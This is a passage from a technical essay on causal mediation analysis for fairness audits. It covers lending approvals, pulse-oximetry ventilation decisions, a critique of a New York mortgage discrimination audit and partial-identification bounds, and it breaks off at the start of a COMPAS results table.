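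Valtanen, Härkänen and colleagues (2026) give the general result in *Mediation analysis in longitudinal intervention studies with an ordinal treatment-dependent confounder*, crediting it to earlier work. They split the expected outcome into a part for the mediator, a part for the intermediate confounder and an interaction between them. The joint distribution appears only in a term that the interaction multiplies, so it has no influence when there is no interaction. Their application is a Finnish trial of diet and exercise advice for preventing diabetes, where the absence of an interaction would be an assumption about human biology. An auditor can check for an interaction by running the model to see whether the same change in savings moves the score by the same amount at every level of credit history.

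Many real models would fail this check. A points-based scorecard passes if it awards points for history and savings separately. Logistic regression adds its terms on a log-odds scale and then converts the total into a probability. Without interaction terms, the average effect on the log-odds is identifiable, but the average effect on the probability is not, because the conversion is nonlinear. A decision tree that uses savings only when the history is poor fails even without such a conversion, because the effect of savings depends on history.

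### What a cut-off does

Lenders seldom give applicants scores. If this lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.5, applicants need a good history or savings, which is the rule from the kite example. If it approves only people who score 1, they need both.

| Outcome | Effect in first population | Effect in second population |
|---|---|---|
| Score, (L + M)/2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Approval at 0.5 or above | 0.12 | 0.36 |
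| Approval at 1 only | 0 | −0.24 |

Under the lenient rule, the effect depends on the share of people who would have a good history only in group 1, since savings can still get them approved. Under the strict rule, it depends on the share who would have a good history only in group 0, since they could lose their savings and be refused. The data determine only the difference between these two shares, which is 0.2. The score is the average of the two rules' decisions, so its effect is the average of their effects, which depends only on that difference.

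An audit that reports only the 0.06 omits the effect on approvals, which are what applicants receive. That effect could be six times as large or have the opposite sign.

Cut-offs also change effects that are identifiable. Plecko and Bareinboim give the example of a company that has hired 49% of women and 51% of men. An accurate score is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man, so a cut-off at one half hires all the men and none of the women, which widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100. They argue that regulators should say whether a business necessity that justifies a difference in scores also justifies the difference added by the cut-off. For a lender with a fixed cut-off, this seems a good reason to audit the decision as well as the score.

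### Pulse oximeters and the decision to ventilate

A doctor reading a medical device is in much the same position as a loan officer reading a score. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood, but it tends to read too high for people with dark skin, so a patient whose oxygen is dangerously low may look safe. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) is an audit of whether these errors affect decisions about invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube.

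In the present notation, A is 1 for Black patients and 0 for white patients. X holds age, gender and measures of earlier illness. L is a set of measurements made after admission, including laboratory values, temperature and breathing rate. M holds the oximeter reading, the more accurate oxygen measurement from arterial blood and the difference between them. Y is either whether the patient received invasive ventilation or how long the first episode lasted. The target is the effect along A → M → Y:

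E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, L(1), M(0, L(1)))]

The nested counterfactual is the one the original lending auditor needed, so L is not a recanting witness and the same formula estimates the counterfactual. The study allows for intermediate confounding, in which race may affect L, and L may affect both the oxygen measurements and the decision.

| Database | Admissions | Effect on chance of ventilation (95% interval) | Effect on duration (95% interval) |
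|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, hospitals across the US | 37,222 | −0.21 points (−0.23 to −0.19) | 2.3 hours (2.2 to 2.5) |
| MIMIC-IV, one Boston hospital | 4,897 | −0.46 points (−0.56 to −0.36) | 7.4 hours (6.9 to 7.9) |

Along this path, being Black made ventilation very slightly less likely but longer. In both databases, the increase in duration was marked when the oximeter read 90–95% and overstated the arterial value by 10 to 20 points, which is where one would expect a misleading device to matter. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may rely on enough other information when deciding whether to ventilate. They also found that omitting L, much as an earlier study had done, could exaggerate the disparity or reverse its direction.

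The effects on the chance of ventilation are too small to accept without caution. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on simulated patients modeled on each database, where they knew the true effect. The method's estimates were off by an average of 0.3 points for eICU and 0.4 for MIMIC-IV, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.4. Those errors are about as large as the effects in the table, and the tests used 32,000 records, far more than MIMIC-IV supplied, so the published intervals are probably too narrow.

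A more basic difficulty is that the formula requires L and M to have no hidden common cause, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is unidentifiable if they have one. For example, a severe lung infection would raise the breathing rate, which is in L, and lower the blood oxygen, which is in M, and the measures of earlier illness might not capture it. A doctor could also notice how ill the patient looks, which gives the hidden cause, U, an arrow to Y.

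M also includes the patient's true oxygen level, or something close to it, so the effect through M combines the device's error with real differences in health. Moving the arterial measurement into L might have helped with both problems. M would then contain only the device's reading, and once the true level is known, the remaining variation in that reading should be mostly device error.

### Who gets into the data

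Audit data contain only people who applied for a loan, or patients who reached the hospital. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that this undermines the independence assumptions behind path-specific effects. In their main example, on sex and law school, the usual models imply that the men who applied would have had the same average grades, had they been born female, as the women who applied. But if women face discouragement, some of those men would never have taken the admission test had they been born female, and the women who did apply may be unusually strong. Sex at birth is close to random in the whole population, but among applicants it is associated with the grades a person would have had as either sex.

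Fawkes and colleagues show that the Adult dataset, a collection of US census records often used to test fairness methods, cannot satisfy the independence assumption for sex. Women are 0.475 times as likely as men to be in the dataset. For the assumption to hold, each woman's chance of inclusion would have to be 0.475 times what it would have been had she been a man, so no woman's chance could exceed 0.475. But any woman in the census who meets the dataset's fixed criteria, such as positive working hours and earnings above $100, is certain to be included. The effects in experiments on this dataset by Chiappa, and by Nabi and Shpitser, are therefore not guaranteed to be identifiable. Fawkes and colleagues leave race out of the argument because they doubt the assumption holds for race in any population.

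Selection into the applicant pool can bias the estimated effect even when the score is additive. Suppose half of the people in group 1 with poor histories don't apply for a loan, and everyone else in the kite example does. Good histories then make up 75% of group 1's applications instead of 60%, and the estimated effect on the score (L + M)/2 rises from 0.06 to 0.105. An audit of repayment has a further selection problem, since a lender sees repayment only from the people it approved.

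Selection can even make a disadvantage look like a benefit. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than a million intensive-care admissions in Australia. Indigenous patients were slightly more likely to die than others, but the estimated direct effect of being Indigenous was a risk of death 0.5 percentage points lower. Plečko and colleagues favor the explanation that poor access to primary care lets preventable illnesses worsen until they need intensive care. Indigenous people were almost three times as likely as others to enter intensive care for a medical reason, so their admissions would include more of the milder cases. The apparent benefit tended to be larger in the age and admission groups where the excess in admissions was larger (correlation 0.45). This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since underlying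 rates of disease could also differ.

The outcome in that case was death, which unrecorded severity can affect directly. If the outcome had been a model's score, this false direct effect would not have appeared, because the auditor can determine the direct effect on the score from the program that computes it.

Black patients in MIMIC-IV had a similar apparent benefit of 1 point, but Plečko and colleagues had no population figures to check whether the explanation held in Boston. The pulse-oximetry study used the same database and restricted it further to stays of at least 24 hours with at least one oximeter reading matched to an arterial measurement. Doctors may be less likely to order an arterial test when the oximeter reading looks reassuring. If so, patients with the most misleading readings are the most likely to be missing from the study.

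## Substitute effects that can still be estimated

An auditor who cannot estimate the effect along A → L → M → Y can still estimate several related quantities, even without knowing how L(0) and L(1) are jointly distributed. Each measures something other than the original effect, and some can be positive even when nobody in the population experiences the kind of effect the quantity is named for.

Adding one arrow to the kite example lets us compare them. Suppose group membership also affects savings directly, perhaps because families in group 1 leave larger inheritances. In group 1, 90% of people with good credit histories and 30% of people with poor ones now have savings. In group 0, the shares are still 80% and 20%. Good histories still make up 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, and the model still approves everyone who has a good history or savings. It approves 72% of group 1 and 52% of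 group 0, a total effect of 0.20. The records include every relevant variable, yet the effect along A → L → M → Y is still 0.12 in the first population and 0.36 in the second.

### The path through savings alone

The effect along A → M → Y never requires credit history to take two values at once, so the records determine it. Starting from group 1, the effect is

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, L(1), M(0, L(1)))]

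The second term is the average that the original lending auditor needed. *On semiparametric estimation of a path-specific effect* (Miles, Shpitser and colleagues, 2017) gives the same formula for it. In the example, 60% of people in group 1 have good histories and get the loan regardless of savings. Of the other 40%, a fifth would have savings if their savings followed the pattern of group 0. The second term is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the effect is 0.72 − 0.68 = 0.04.

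Starting from group 0 instead gives 0.58 − 0.52 = 0.06. Being in group 1 raises the chance of having savings by ten percentage points, whether credit history is good or poor. But savings make a difference only for people with poor histories, who make up 40% of group 1 and 60% of group 0.

Miles and colleagues developed the method for a study comparing two HIV drug combinations in Nigeria. As in Shpitser's HIV example, L represents side effects, which can make patients skip pills and can also affect health in other ways. The effect along A → M → Y includes only changes in pill-taking that side effects did not cause. In lending, an auditor can use this effect to examine how much unequal inheritances, for example, affect approvals apart from any damage to credit histories. It does not address the complaint that the lender penalizes people again for savings they lost because of a poor credit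 history.

The assumptions, including cross-world independence, are the same as for the original auditor's effect. The estimator that Miles and colleagues propose uses models of group membership, credit history, savings and the outcome, but not all four need to be correct. It converges on the right answer if the membership and savings models are correct, or if the outcome and history models are correct along with either of the other two. An auditor who can run the lender's program already knows the outcome model exactly, so only two of the other three, in any combination, need to be correct.

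### Credit history and savings as one mediator

The auditor can also stop trying to separate L from M and measure everything that reaches the decision through either of them:

E[Y(0, L(1), M(1, L(1)))] − E[Y(0)]

To compute the first term, the auditor takes the history and savings of each person in group 1, then looks up how the lender treats a file from group 0 with the same values. A hidden common cause of L and M again doesn't bias the estimate. In the example, the effect is 0.20, which equals the total effect because the program doesn't use group membership as an input.

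This answers the question of how much of the disparity would persist if the program ignored group membership, which a lender might reasonably face. It suits a standard that judges the contents of the file as a whole, but not the auditor with the kite problem, who accepts one of the paths inside the 0.20 and objects to another. That auditor can at most split the 0.20 into 0.04 for A → M → Y and 0.16 for the two paths through credit history, or into 0.06 and 0.14 when starting from group 0.

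### Random draws of savings

Interventional effects are a popular substitute in applied work. They replace a person's own counterfactual savings with a random draw. Let G(0) be a draw from the savings of people in group 0 with the same baseline characteristics, and let G(1) be the corresponding draw from group 1. The interventional indirect effect is E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))], and the interventional direct effect is E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))].

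The draw has no connection with the person's own credit history, so the joint distribution of L(0) and L(1) drops out. The analyst also needs no cross-world assumption. X must still contain the confounders of A with M and Y, and X and L together must contain those of M and Y. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, gives the formula for the indirect effect:

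Σ E[Y | A=1, l, m, x] · P(l | A=1, x) · {P(m | A=1, x) − P(m | A=0, x)} · P(x)

In the example, 66% of group 1 and 44% of group 0 have savings. This difference affects only the 40% of group 1 with poor histories, so the interventional effect is 0.4 × 0.22 = 0.088. The natural indirect effect through savings, which it is meant to resemble, is 0.04 in the first population and −0.20 in the second.

Miles raises a more basic problem than a difference in size. An indirect effect should be zero if group membership does not change anyone's approval by changing their savings. Miles calls this the *sharp null criterion* and proves that interventional effects can violate it. The following case uses the same approval rule but three grades of credit history.

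| Credit history | Share of group 0 | Share of group 1 | Share with savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Good | 37.5% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Excellent | 12.5% | 37.5% | 90% |

Suppose the same people would have poor histories in either group. Their savings would then be the same in either group too. Group membership changes the savings of some of the others, but the lender approves them with or without savings. So nobody's approval depends on a change in savings, and the approval rate is 75% in both groups.

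Overall, though, 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 have savings. Random draws apply that difference to the people with poor histories, who need savings to get a loan. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, even though the total effect is zero.

Tyler VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen, two of the statisticians who developed these effects, had anticipated such cases and thought them extremely unusual. The exposure would have to change the mediator only in people for whom the mediator makes no difference. Lending may come closer to this than most fields, because savings often matter least to applicants with the best credit. Miles also shows that even if the exposure changes the mediator for some people whose outcome depends on it, the interventional effect shows whether an indirect effect exists but can still have the wrong sign.

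Another reply is that the effect describes a policy that changes the distribution of mediators, not a mechanism inside each person. *Targeting mediating mechanisms of social disparities with an interventional effects framework* (2024), a study of the gender pay gap in western Germany, accepts Miles's criticism but argues that the effects can still be useful. *Causal machine learning for high-dimensional mediation analysis using interventional effects* (2025) defines the effects through imaginary trials. One trial would give people with overweight or obesity the distribution of metabolic and inflammatory mediators expected if they had neither. Miles accepts interpretations of this kind, especially in research on disparities, where the aim may be to find something worth equalizing.

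On this reading, the 0.088 compares two ways of handing out savings to group 1. Oddly, both ignore credit history. Even if everyone in group 1 drew savings from their own group's distribution, the group's approvals would rise from 72% to 86.4%, since more of the savings would go to people with poor histories. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) notes that the direct and indirect effects add up to an analogue of the total effect. In the example they add up to the real total, 0.20, but only because the reshuffling raises approvals by 14.4 percentage points in both groups.

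An auditor who wants a policy without the reshuffling can draw each person's savings from members of the other group who have the same credit history. This gives the formula of Miles and colleagues again, with an effect of 0.04, but the policy then covers only the path A → M → Y.

### Random draws of credit history

Díaz (2023), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, randomizes the earlier mediator instead. The idea comes from audit studies. In one, doctors who care for newborns read about a woman in imminent labor and said how likely they were to recommend intensive care. The researchers chose the woman's race and social position at random, which changed the information the doctors received without changing any patient's race.

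An *information-transfer intervention* extends this to any arrow in a graph. The person keeps their own value of A, but the chosen arrow carries a random value of A drawn from people with the same baseline characteristics. Díaz measures influence as the part of the covariance between A and Y that disappears when such random draws replace A on every arrow leaving it. In the lending example, with two groups of equal size and no baseline differences, that part is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. This value reflects how closely approvals follow group membership under the current system. Díaz calls such measures descriptive rather than prescriptive, so they should not be used to forecast what a policy would achieve.

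Sending noise along arrows out of A does not separate the two paths through credit history. For that, Díaz adds an independent copy of credit history, T(a), drawn at random from the distribution of L(a) given the baseline characteristics. Vo, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Recanting twins*, supply the name for these copies. The real history determines savings while its twin goes to the program, or the other way round. The effect along A → L → M → Y becomes

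E[Y(0, T(0), M(1, L(1)))] − E[Y(0, T(0), M(1, L(0)))]

In both terms, the program receives a good history in 40% of cases. In the other 60%, approval depends on savings, which 66% of people have if savings follow L(1) and 54% have if they follow L(0). The effect is 0.6 × (0.66 − 0.54) = 0.072. For the effect along A → L → Y, the program receives the real history and the twin determines savings.

| Path | Twin effect | True effect, first population | True effect, second population |
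|---|---|---|---|
| A → L → Y | 0.068 | 0.02 | −0.22 |
| A → L → M → Y | 0.072 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| A → M → Y | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The actual effect along one path through credit history is six times as large as the effect along the other in the first population, and the two have opposite signs in the second. The twin effects, however, make the two paths look about equally important.

Díaz's decomposition also contains a remainder, which is zero when L is not an intermediate confounder. Vo and colleagues propose testing whether the remainder is zero, and suggest that an analyst who finds no evidence that it differs from zero might interpret the twin effects as ordinary path-specific effects. The lending example shows that this interpretation can be wrong even with unlimited data. The three effects in the table add up to 0.20, so the remainder is exactly zero, although credit history affects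 both savings and approval. Its two parts, −0.144 and +0.144, cancel because credit histories are equally varied in the two groups.

Díaz proposes the twins to avoid Miles's objection and states a theorem that a twin effect is zero whenever its path carries no effect for any individual. The example with three grades of history is an original counterexample. Nobody in it experiences an effect along A → L → M → Y, but the twin effect is 0.10. Half of the twins have poor histories, so people who would have had good or excellent histories in either group are sometimes evaluated with a poor one and then need savings to get a loan. The theorem would hold under the stronger premise that the change in savings makes no difference to anyone at any credit history, including histories the person would never have had.

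Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, compared twin effects with the true ones in 320 simulated settings across four scenarios. Depending on the scenario, the twin and true effects differed in sign in 5% to 43% of cases and in which path mattered more in 15% to 56%. The disagreement depended strongly on the correlation between L(0) and L(1), which cannot be estimated from any data. An auditor who uses twin effects to decide which of two paths a lender should fix first therefore runs a considerable risk of choosing the wrong one.

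### Splitting group membership into parts

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) avoids nested counterfactuals by dividing the cause into components. In its example, smoking raises the risk of a heart attack partly through high blood pressure. If nicotine acts only through blood pressure and the other toxins have no effect on blood pressure, the direct effect of smoking is the effect of nicotine-free cigarettes compared with no smoking. Researchers can estimate this *separable effect* from data on ordinary smokers and later check it in a trial of nicotine-free cigarettes.

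Being able to check assumptions matters because cross-world assumptions can fail undetected. Robins and colleagues imagine a trial that randomly gives people ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, and provides a clinic to treat a harmful immune reaction to it. A second study follows people outside the trial, who decide for themselves whether to take the drug and have no clinic. A is being in the trial, M is taking the drug and Y is poor vision. Willingness to accept treatment affects who takes the drug outside the trial and who accepts the clinic's help inside it. It doesn't confound the drug's effect on vision in either setting, so an experiment that assigned both A and M would reveal no problem. But the choice a person would make outside the trial still predicts how well they would see inside it, which violates cross-world independence.

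An auditor of a lender's program can easily separate one component of A, the group recorded in the file, by changing only that record. Separating the rest of A is harder because the auditor would need one component that affects only credit history, such as past refusals by lenders, and another that affects only savings, such as inheritance. Past refusals could easily affect savings too, for instance by keeping people from buying a home.

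Even a perfect separation would not solve the problem in the kite graph. The component that changes credit history changes it for both the program and savings, so its effect combines both paths through L. Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect*, likewise conclude that separable effects do not capture the indirect effect when there is an intermediate confounder. They also find that, in simpler graphs without one, the separable indirect effect can be non-zero even when savings carry no effect for anyone. This can happen if the "savings" component also affects some people's approvals directly and these direct effects cancel on average.

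Vo and colleagues also consider splitting credit history, for example into the record that the lender reads and the interest people paid because of their history. A government could delete old defaults from credit files without refunding any interest, so such a split is conceivable. With both splits, the twin effects need no cross-world assumption, and an experiment could in principle test them. However, the experiment would test random combinations of records and interest payments, not the combination that would have arisen for each applicant.

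### Assumptions that restore the original effect

Shrier (2024), in *Recanting witness and natural direct effects*, argues that the usual formulas for natural effects answer no meaningful question when there is a recanting witness. Blocking the arrow from L to M also removes variation in savings that had nothing to do with A, and blocking the arrow from A to L also removes the effect along A → L → Y. Shrier is right about the formulas, but the original question still has a definite answer in each of the two lending populations. The auditor cannot tell which population the records came from.

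*Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) shows that the usual independence assumptions are enough once an analyst specifies the joint distribution of L(0) and L(1). Analysts most often do this by assuming *monotonicity*, which means that group membership never moves anyone's credit history in the unexpected direction. When credit history has two grades, monotonicity fixes the joint distribution, and the answer is 0.12.

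With three grades, assuming that nobody does worse is no longer enough to determine the joint distribution. Suppose half of group 0 has poor histories and half has good ones, while half of group 1 has good histories and half has excellent ones. Moving from group 0 to group 1 could raise everyone by one grade, or it could raise half the people from poor to excellent and leave the rest at good. Nobody does worse in either case, but the joint distributions differ.

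Monotonicity may also be false. Discrimination usually harms credit histories, but a lender who unfairly refuses someone a loan they could not have repaid may save them from a default.

Le and colleagues discuss a stronger assumption, under which A shifts L by the same amount for everyone with the same baseline characteristics, so L(0) determines L(1). In their fully linear model, which allows savings to matter more at some credit histories than at others, the twin effects then equal the true ones. A constant shift implies that credit scores are equally spread out in the two groups among people with the same baseline characteristics, so an auditor can sometimes refute it. Equal spread doesn't prove a constant shift, though, since people's ranks within the distribution could have changed.

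The auditor can also make assumptions about how the outcome depends on its inputs. If the program adds separate terms for history and savings, the interventional, twin and natural effects agree. Miles gives another condition, that the average gain from extra savings is the same in both groups among people with the same baseline characteristics and the same M(0). The interventional and natural indirect effects then agree even if L is an intermediate confounder. The "history or savings" rule fails this condition, because anyone whose history improves from poor to good no longer needs savings. If none of these assumptions is believable, an auditor who still wants the original effect can only report a range of possible values.

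### An audit of New York mortgages

In *Decomposing Discrimination*, Rajamanickam (2026) applied interventional effects to 89,465 home-purchase mortgage applications in New York State in 2022, which lenders reported under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Lenders denied 9.5% of the 82,721 white applicants and 17.0% of the 6,744 Black applicants, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. Rajamanickam estimated a total effect of 7.9 points from a random sample of 30,000 applications.

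| Effect on denial | Estimate in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional indirect, through finances | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |
| Interventional direct | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |

Rajamanickam attributes the indirect effect, about 77% of the total, to financial circumstances shaped by structural inequality. The remaining 23% is supposed to be a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination.

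The audit used four financial mediators: debt-to-income ratio, loan-to-value ratio, income, and credit score. It did not include savings. The data had no credit scores, so Rajamanickam inferred which fifth of the score distribution each applicant fell into, using the interest rate if the lender had made the loan and the stated reason for denial if the lender had denied it.

The inferred score is therefore partly a consequence of the decision it is used to explain. If a lender refused someone because of race and wrote "credit history" on the form, the audit would record a low score and could count the denial as an effect of finances. Rajamanickam treats the problem as ordinary measurement error, which would probably make the indirect effect look too small. But errors that depend on the outcome can bias the estimate in either direction.

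The audit treats the four mediators as a bundle, so at best it estimates their joint effect. It also reports separate figures, including 2.4 points for debt-to-income ratio and 1.4 for income. To get these, Rajamanickam multiplied the estimated effect of race on each mediator by that mediator's estimated effect on denial, then scaled the products to add up to 6.1. But income is the denominator of the debt-to-income ratio, so part of income's effect must pass through the ratio. The separate figures are therefore not path-specific effects and should not guide decisions about which mediator to address.

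Rajamanickam's main theoretical claim is that the direct and indirect effects remain identifiable even if unmeasured causes affect both finances and denial. The proof assumes that, given X, race is independent of the potential outcomes Y(a, m) and the potential mediators M(a). Its first step then sets

E[Y(a, m) | x] = E[Y(a, m) | A=a, x] = E[Y | A=a, m, x]

The first equality follows from the assumptions, but the second does not. Among people with A=a and M=m, the observed Y is Y(a, m), but the middle expression averages over everyone with A=a, whatever their finances. Replacing that average with one over people with M=m requires finances to be independent of Y(a, m) given race and X. This is the assumption of no hidden confounding that the audit is supposed to avoid.

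For example, let M be 1 for applicants with heavy debts, Y be 1 for a denial, and U be 1 for applicants who have recently lost a job, which the data do not record. U is 1 with probability 1/2, regardless of race. The lender denies everyone who has recently lost a job and nobody else, so Y = U, and neither race nor debt affects denial.

| | A = 1 | A = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with heavy debts if U = 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
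| Share with heavy debts if U = 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Share with heavy debts overall | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Denial rate among people with heavy debts | 0.643 | 0.833 |
| Denial rate among everyone else | 0.167 | 0.357 |

The audit's assumptions all hold here, and both true effects are zero. The formula for the indirect effect multiplies the difference in denial rates between indebted and other members of group 1 by the difference in debt between the groups, which gives (0.643 − 0.167) × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.19. The formula for the direct effect compares people with the same debts and gives −0.19, because the denial rate is 0.19 lower in group 1 at either level of debt. Heavy debts are common in group 1 even among people who have kept their jobs, so heavy debt is a weaker sign of job loss there than in group 0.

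Exchanging the two debt rows reverses both results. U would then have to make an applicant's finances look better while making denial more likely. A large deposit from an undocumented source might do this, since it reduces the loan but worries the lender. The formulas would give an estimate of 19 points of direct discrimination for a lender who did not discriminate. Rajamanickam proposes that a clearly positive direct effect is "defensible evidence of direct discrimination" because the true effect must be at least as large, but here the true effect is zero.

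The proof of that lower bound has a separate flaw. It relies on a person's own M(0) being higher, on average, than a random draw from the distribution of M(0), which is impossible because the two have the same distribution.

The audit's sensitivity analysis does not detect the problem either. By that analysis, a hidden confounder could explain away the direct effect only if its risk ratios with race and with denial were both at least 1.68. In the example, U is not associated with race, yet it shifts the estimate by 19 points.

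If the recorded variables included every common cause of finances and denial, and the inferred credit scores were sound, the formulas would correctly split the gap into the part that runs through the four mediators together and the part that doesn't. But Rajamanickam's own causal graph includes inherited wealth, school quality and neighborhood disinvestment as unmeasured causes of both finances and denial. If that graph is right, the mortgage data can't determine either the 77% or the 23%.

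## Bounds when no single answer exists

An auditor who can't tell which population the lender's records came from can still report the smallest and largest values of the effect that are compatible with the records and the causal graph. Statisticians call this *partial identification*. In the kite example, where the lender approves everyone with a good credit history or savings, the effect along A → L → M → Y is between 0.12 and 0.36, so this path raises group 1's approval rate by at least 12 percentage points.

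### Counting response types

The PC-Fairness method of Wu and colleagues finds such intervals for any graph whose variables take a limited number of values. It adapts a technique that Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl published in 1994. The hidden causes of someone's credit history may vary endlessly, but if a history is either good or poor, it can respond to group membership in only four ways. The auditor can therefore track these *response types* instead of the hidden causes. Let p be the share of people who would have a good history in both groups.

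| Response type | L(0) | L(1) | Share of people | Change in chance of approval along the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always good | good | good | p | 0 |
| Good only in group 1 | poor | good | 0.6 − p | 0.6 |
| Good only in group 0 | good | poor | 0.4 − p | 0 |
| Always poor | poor | poor | p | 0 |

The shares must match the records, in which 40% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 have good histories, so p is the only unknown. No share can be negative, so p lies between 0 and 0.4. The effect is 0.6 × (0.6 − p), which falls from 0.36 to 0.12 as p rises from 0 to 0.4.

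Larger problems have many unknown shares, but the effect and the constraints are still weighted sums of them. Linear programming, a standard optimization technique, can therefore find the effect's minimum and maximum. The interval is as narrow as the data and graph allow, because the types cover every causal model that fits. Miles, Kanki and colleagues (2015), in *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect*, derived the same limits on p for an intermediate confounder with two values.

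The interval of 0.12 to 0.36 assumes that people's credit-history types are unrelated to their savings types. If financial caution might affect both, the auditor has to consider all sixteen combinations of types. An original calculation for the kite example then gives a wider interval of 0.04 to 0.44, which is still entirely above zero. The interval is the same if the auditor rules out a hidden common cause, keeps every independence that an experiment could check, and gives up only cross-world independence.

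### What knowledge of credit histories buys

Any further information about p narrows the original interval.

| What the auditor assumes | Possible p | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0 to 0.4 | 0.12 to 0.36 |
| People with a good history in one group are at least as likely as others to have one in the other group | 0.24 to 0.4 | 0.12 to 0.216 |
| At most 5% of people would have a good history only in group 0 | 0.35 to 0.4 | 0.12 to 0.15 |
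| Nobody would have a good history only in group 0 (monotonicity) | 0.4 | 0.12 |

The assumption in the second row is probably the easiest to defend, since traits that help people repay loans should help them in either group. This assumption narrows the interval by more than half.

Measuring a baseline characteristic can also narrow the bounds. Suppose half the applicants are older, and 70% of older people would have good histories in group 0 and 90% in group 1. For younger people, the shares are 10% and 30%. At least 60% of the older half must then have good histories in both groups, so p is at least 0.3 overall and the effect is at most 0.18. The averages for the whole population haven't changed, and the auditor has assumed nothing new about how L(0) and L(1) are related.

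In real data, the choice of assumption can decide the conclusion. In a comparison of HIV drugs among 6,627 patients in Nigeria, Miles and colleagues asked how much of the difference in treatment failure came from skipped doses. Side effects and earlier dose-taking were intermediate confounders. Ignoring the side effects gave a very small but statistically significant negative indirect effect. Assuming no interaction between the mediator and the intermediate confounders gave a significant positive effect, although a test suggested this assumption was false. Under monotonicity, the effect was not significant. Without assuming cross-world independence, the intervals were wide and included zero however the analyst handled the side effects.

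The auditor can also use the interval to check a substitute effect. In the kite example, the recanting-twin effect for A → L → M → Y is 0.072, which is below the true effect in every population that fits the records. For yes-or-no outcomes, Le and colleagues propose a limit on the gap between the twin and true effects, so that analysts can judge how good the approximation is. Here the limit is 0.592, which is too loose to help. They also suggest comparing the combined effect of both paths through L under the two definitions, since any difference would prove that at least one twin effect is wrong. Both combined effects are 0.16 here, so the comparison reveals no problem.

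### From an interval to a verdict

Wu and colleagues judge fairness from an interval by choosing a tolerance, τ. A model is fair if the whole interval lies between −τ and τ, and unfair if the whole interval lies above τ or below −τ. Otherwise the data are insufficient to determine whether it is fair. The kite interval runs from 0.12 to 0.36, so the lender's model is unfair at a tolerance of 0.1, undecided at 0.2, and fair at 0.4.

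An interval that contains zero does not show that a lender's decisions are fair. Under the strict cut-off, which requires both a good history and savings, the effect along the path is between −0.24 and 0. The auditor can rule out that the path helps group 1 but can't show that it harms them. The effect on the underlying score is exactly 0.06, which passes at a tolerance of 0.1.

Both ends of the interval have sampling error when they are estimated from real records. After allowing for that error, the auditor can support a charge only if the end nearer to zero is still beyond the tolerance, and can clear the lender only if both ends are still within the tolerance.

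In 2019, Wu and colleagues created two artificial datasets with four yes-or-no variables, one of them a recanting witness. Without hidden confounding, their method bounded the effect between 0.177 and 0.184, and the true effect was 0.179. The whole interval was above the tolerance of 0.1, which clearly indicated discrimination. An earlier method was inconclusive because its interval, −0.26 to 0.27, included values both above and below the tolerance.

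The results on the dataset with a hidden confounder were much less encouraging. Wu and colleagues calculated intervals for four subgroups and presented them as validation because each contained the true effect. But all four intervals were exactly 1 wide. One ran from −0.45 to 0.55 around a true effect of 0.15. Each effect is the difference between an unknown probability, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a probability known from the data, so an auditor would get an interval of width 1 without any causal analysis.

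Another test used the Adult census data, but it measured total effects, not effects along particular paths. Of eight groups defined by age, education and marital status, four had an effect clearly above 0.1, one was within the tolerance and three were undecided. The earlier method had left four undecided.

### How the computation grows

The number of response types rises very quickly with the number of causes. A yes-or-no variable has 4 types with one yes-or-no cause, 16 with two, 256 with three and 65,536 with four. Variables with more than two values increase the number further. In the full lending graph, savings depend on group membership and credit history. Two groups and five grades of history give ten combinations of causes, so with five bands of savings there are 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, savings types.

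In a kite without hidden confounding, the method of Wu and colleagues needs response types only for the witness, which has 25 if history has five grades. If L and M share a hidden cause, the auditor must consider every pair of their types, about 244 million in this example. Access to the lender's program helps because the auditor then needs no response types for approval.

### The COMPAS study

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) treat each hidden confounder as a variable with a limited number of states instead of listing the types, and they prove that this loses no generality. Each confounder needs one more state than the number of possible combinations of the observed variables involved, so four yes-or-no variables require 17 states and five require 33.

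Rho and colleagues' method starts with Fast Causal Inference (FCI), an algorithm that finds which causal graphs could have produced the patterns of dependence in the data. The analyst discards graphs that conflict with background knowledge. A sampling program then assigns a possible hidden state to every record, adjusts the causal functions to reproduce the records, draws new probabilities for the hidden states and calculates the effect. The program repeats these steps many times. Rho and colleagues discarded the first 2,000 rounds, kept the next 4,000 and reported the middle 95% of the results.

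They applied the method to COMPAS, the Northpointe risk score for criminal defendants. Y was a score above 5 out of 10. The other variables, apart from the protected attributes, were whether the charge was a felony and whether the defendant had more than two prior offenses. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Protected attribute | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect | Raw gap |
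|---|---|---|---|---|
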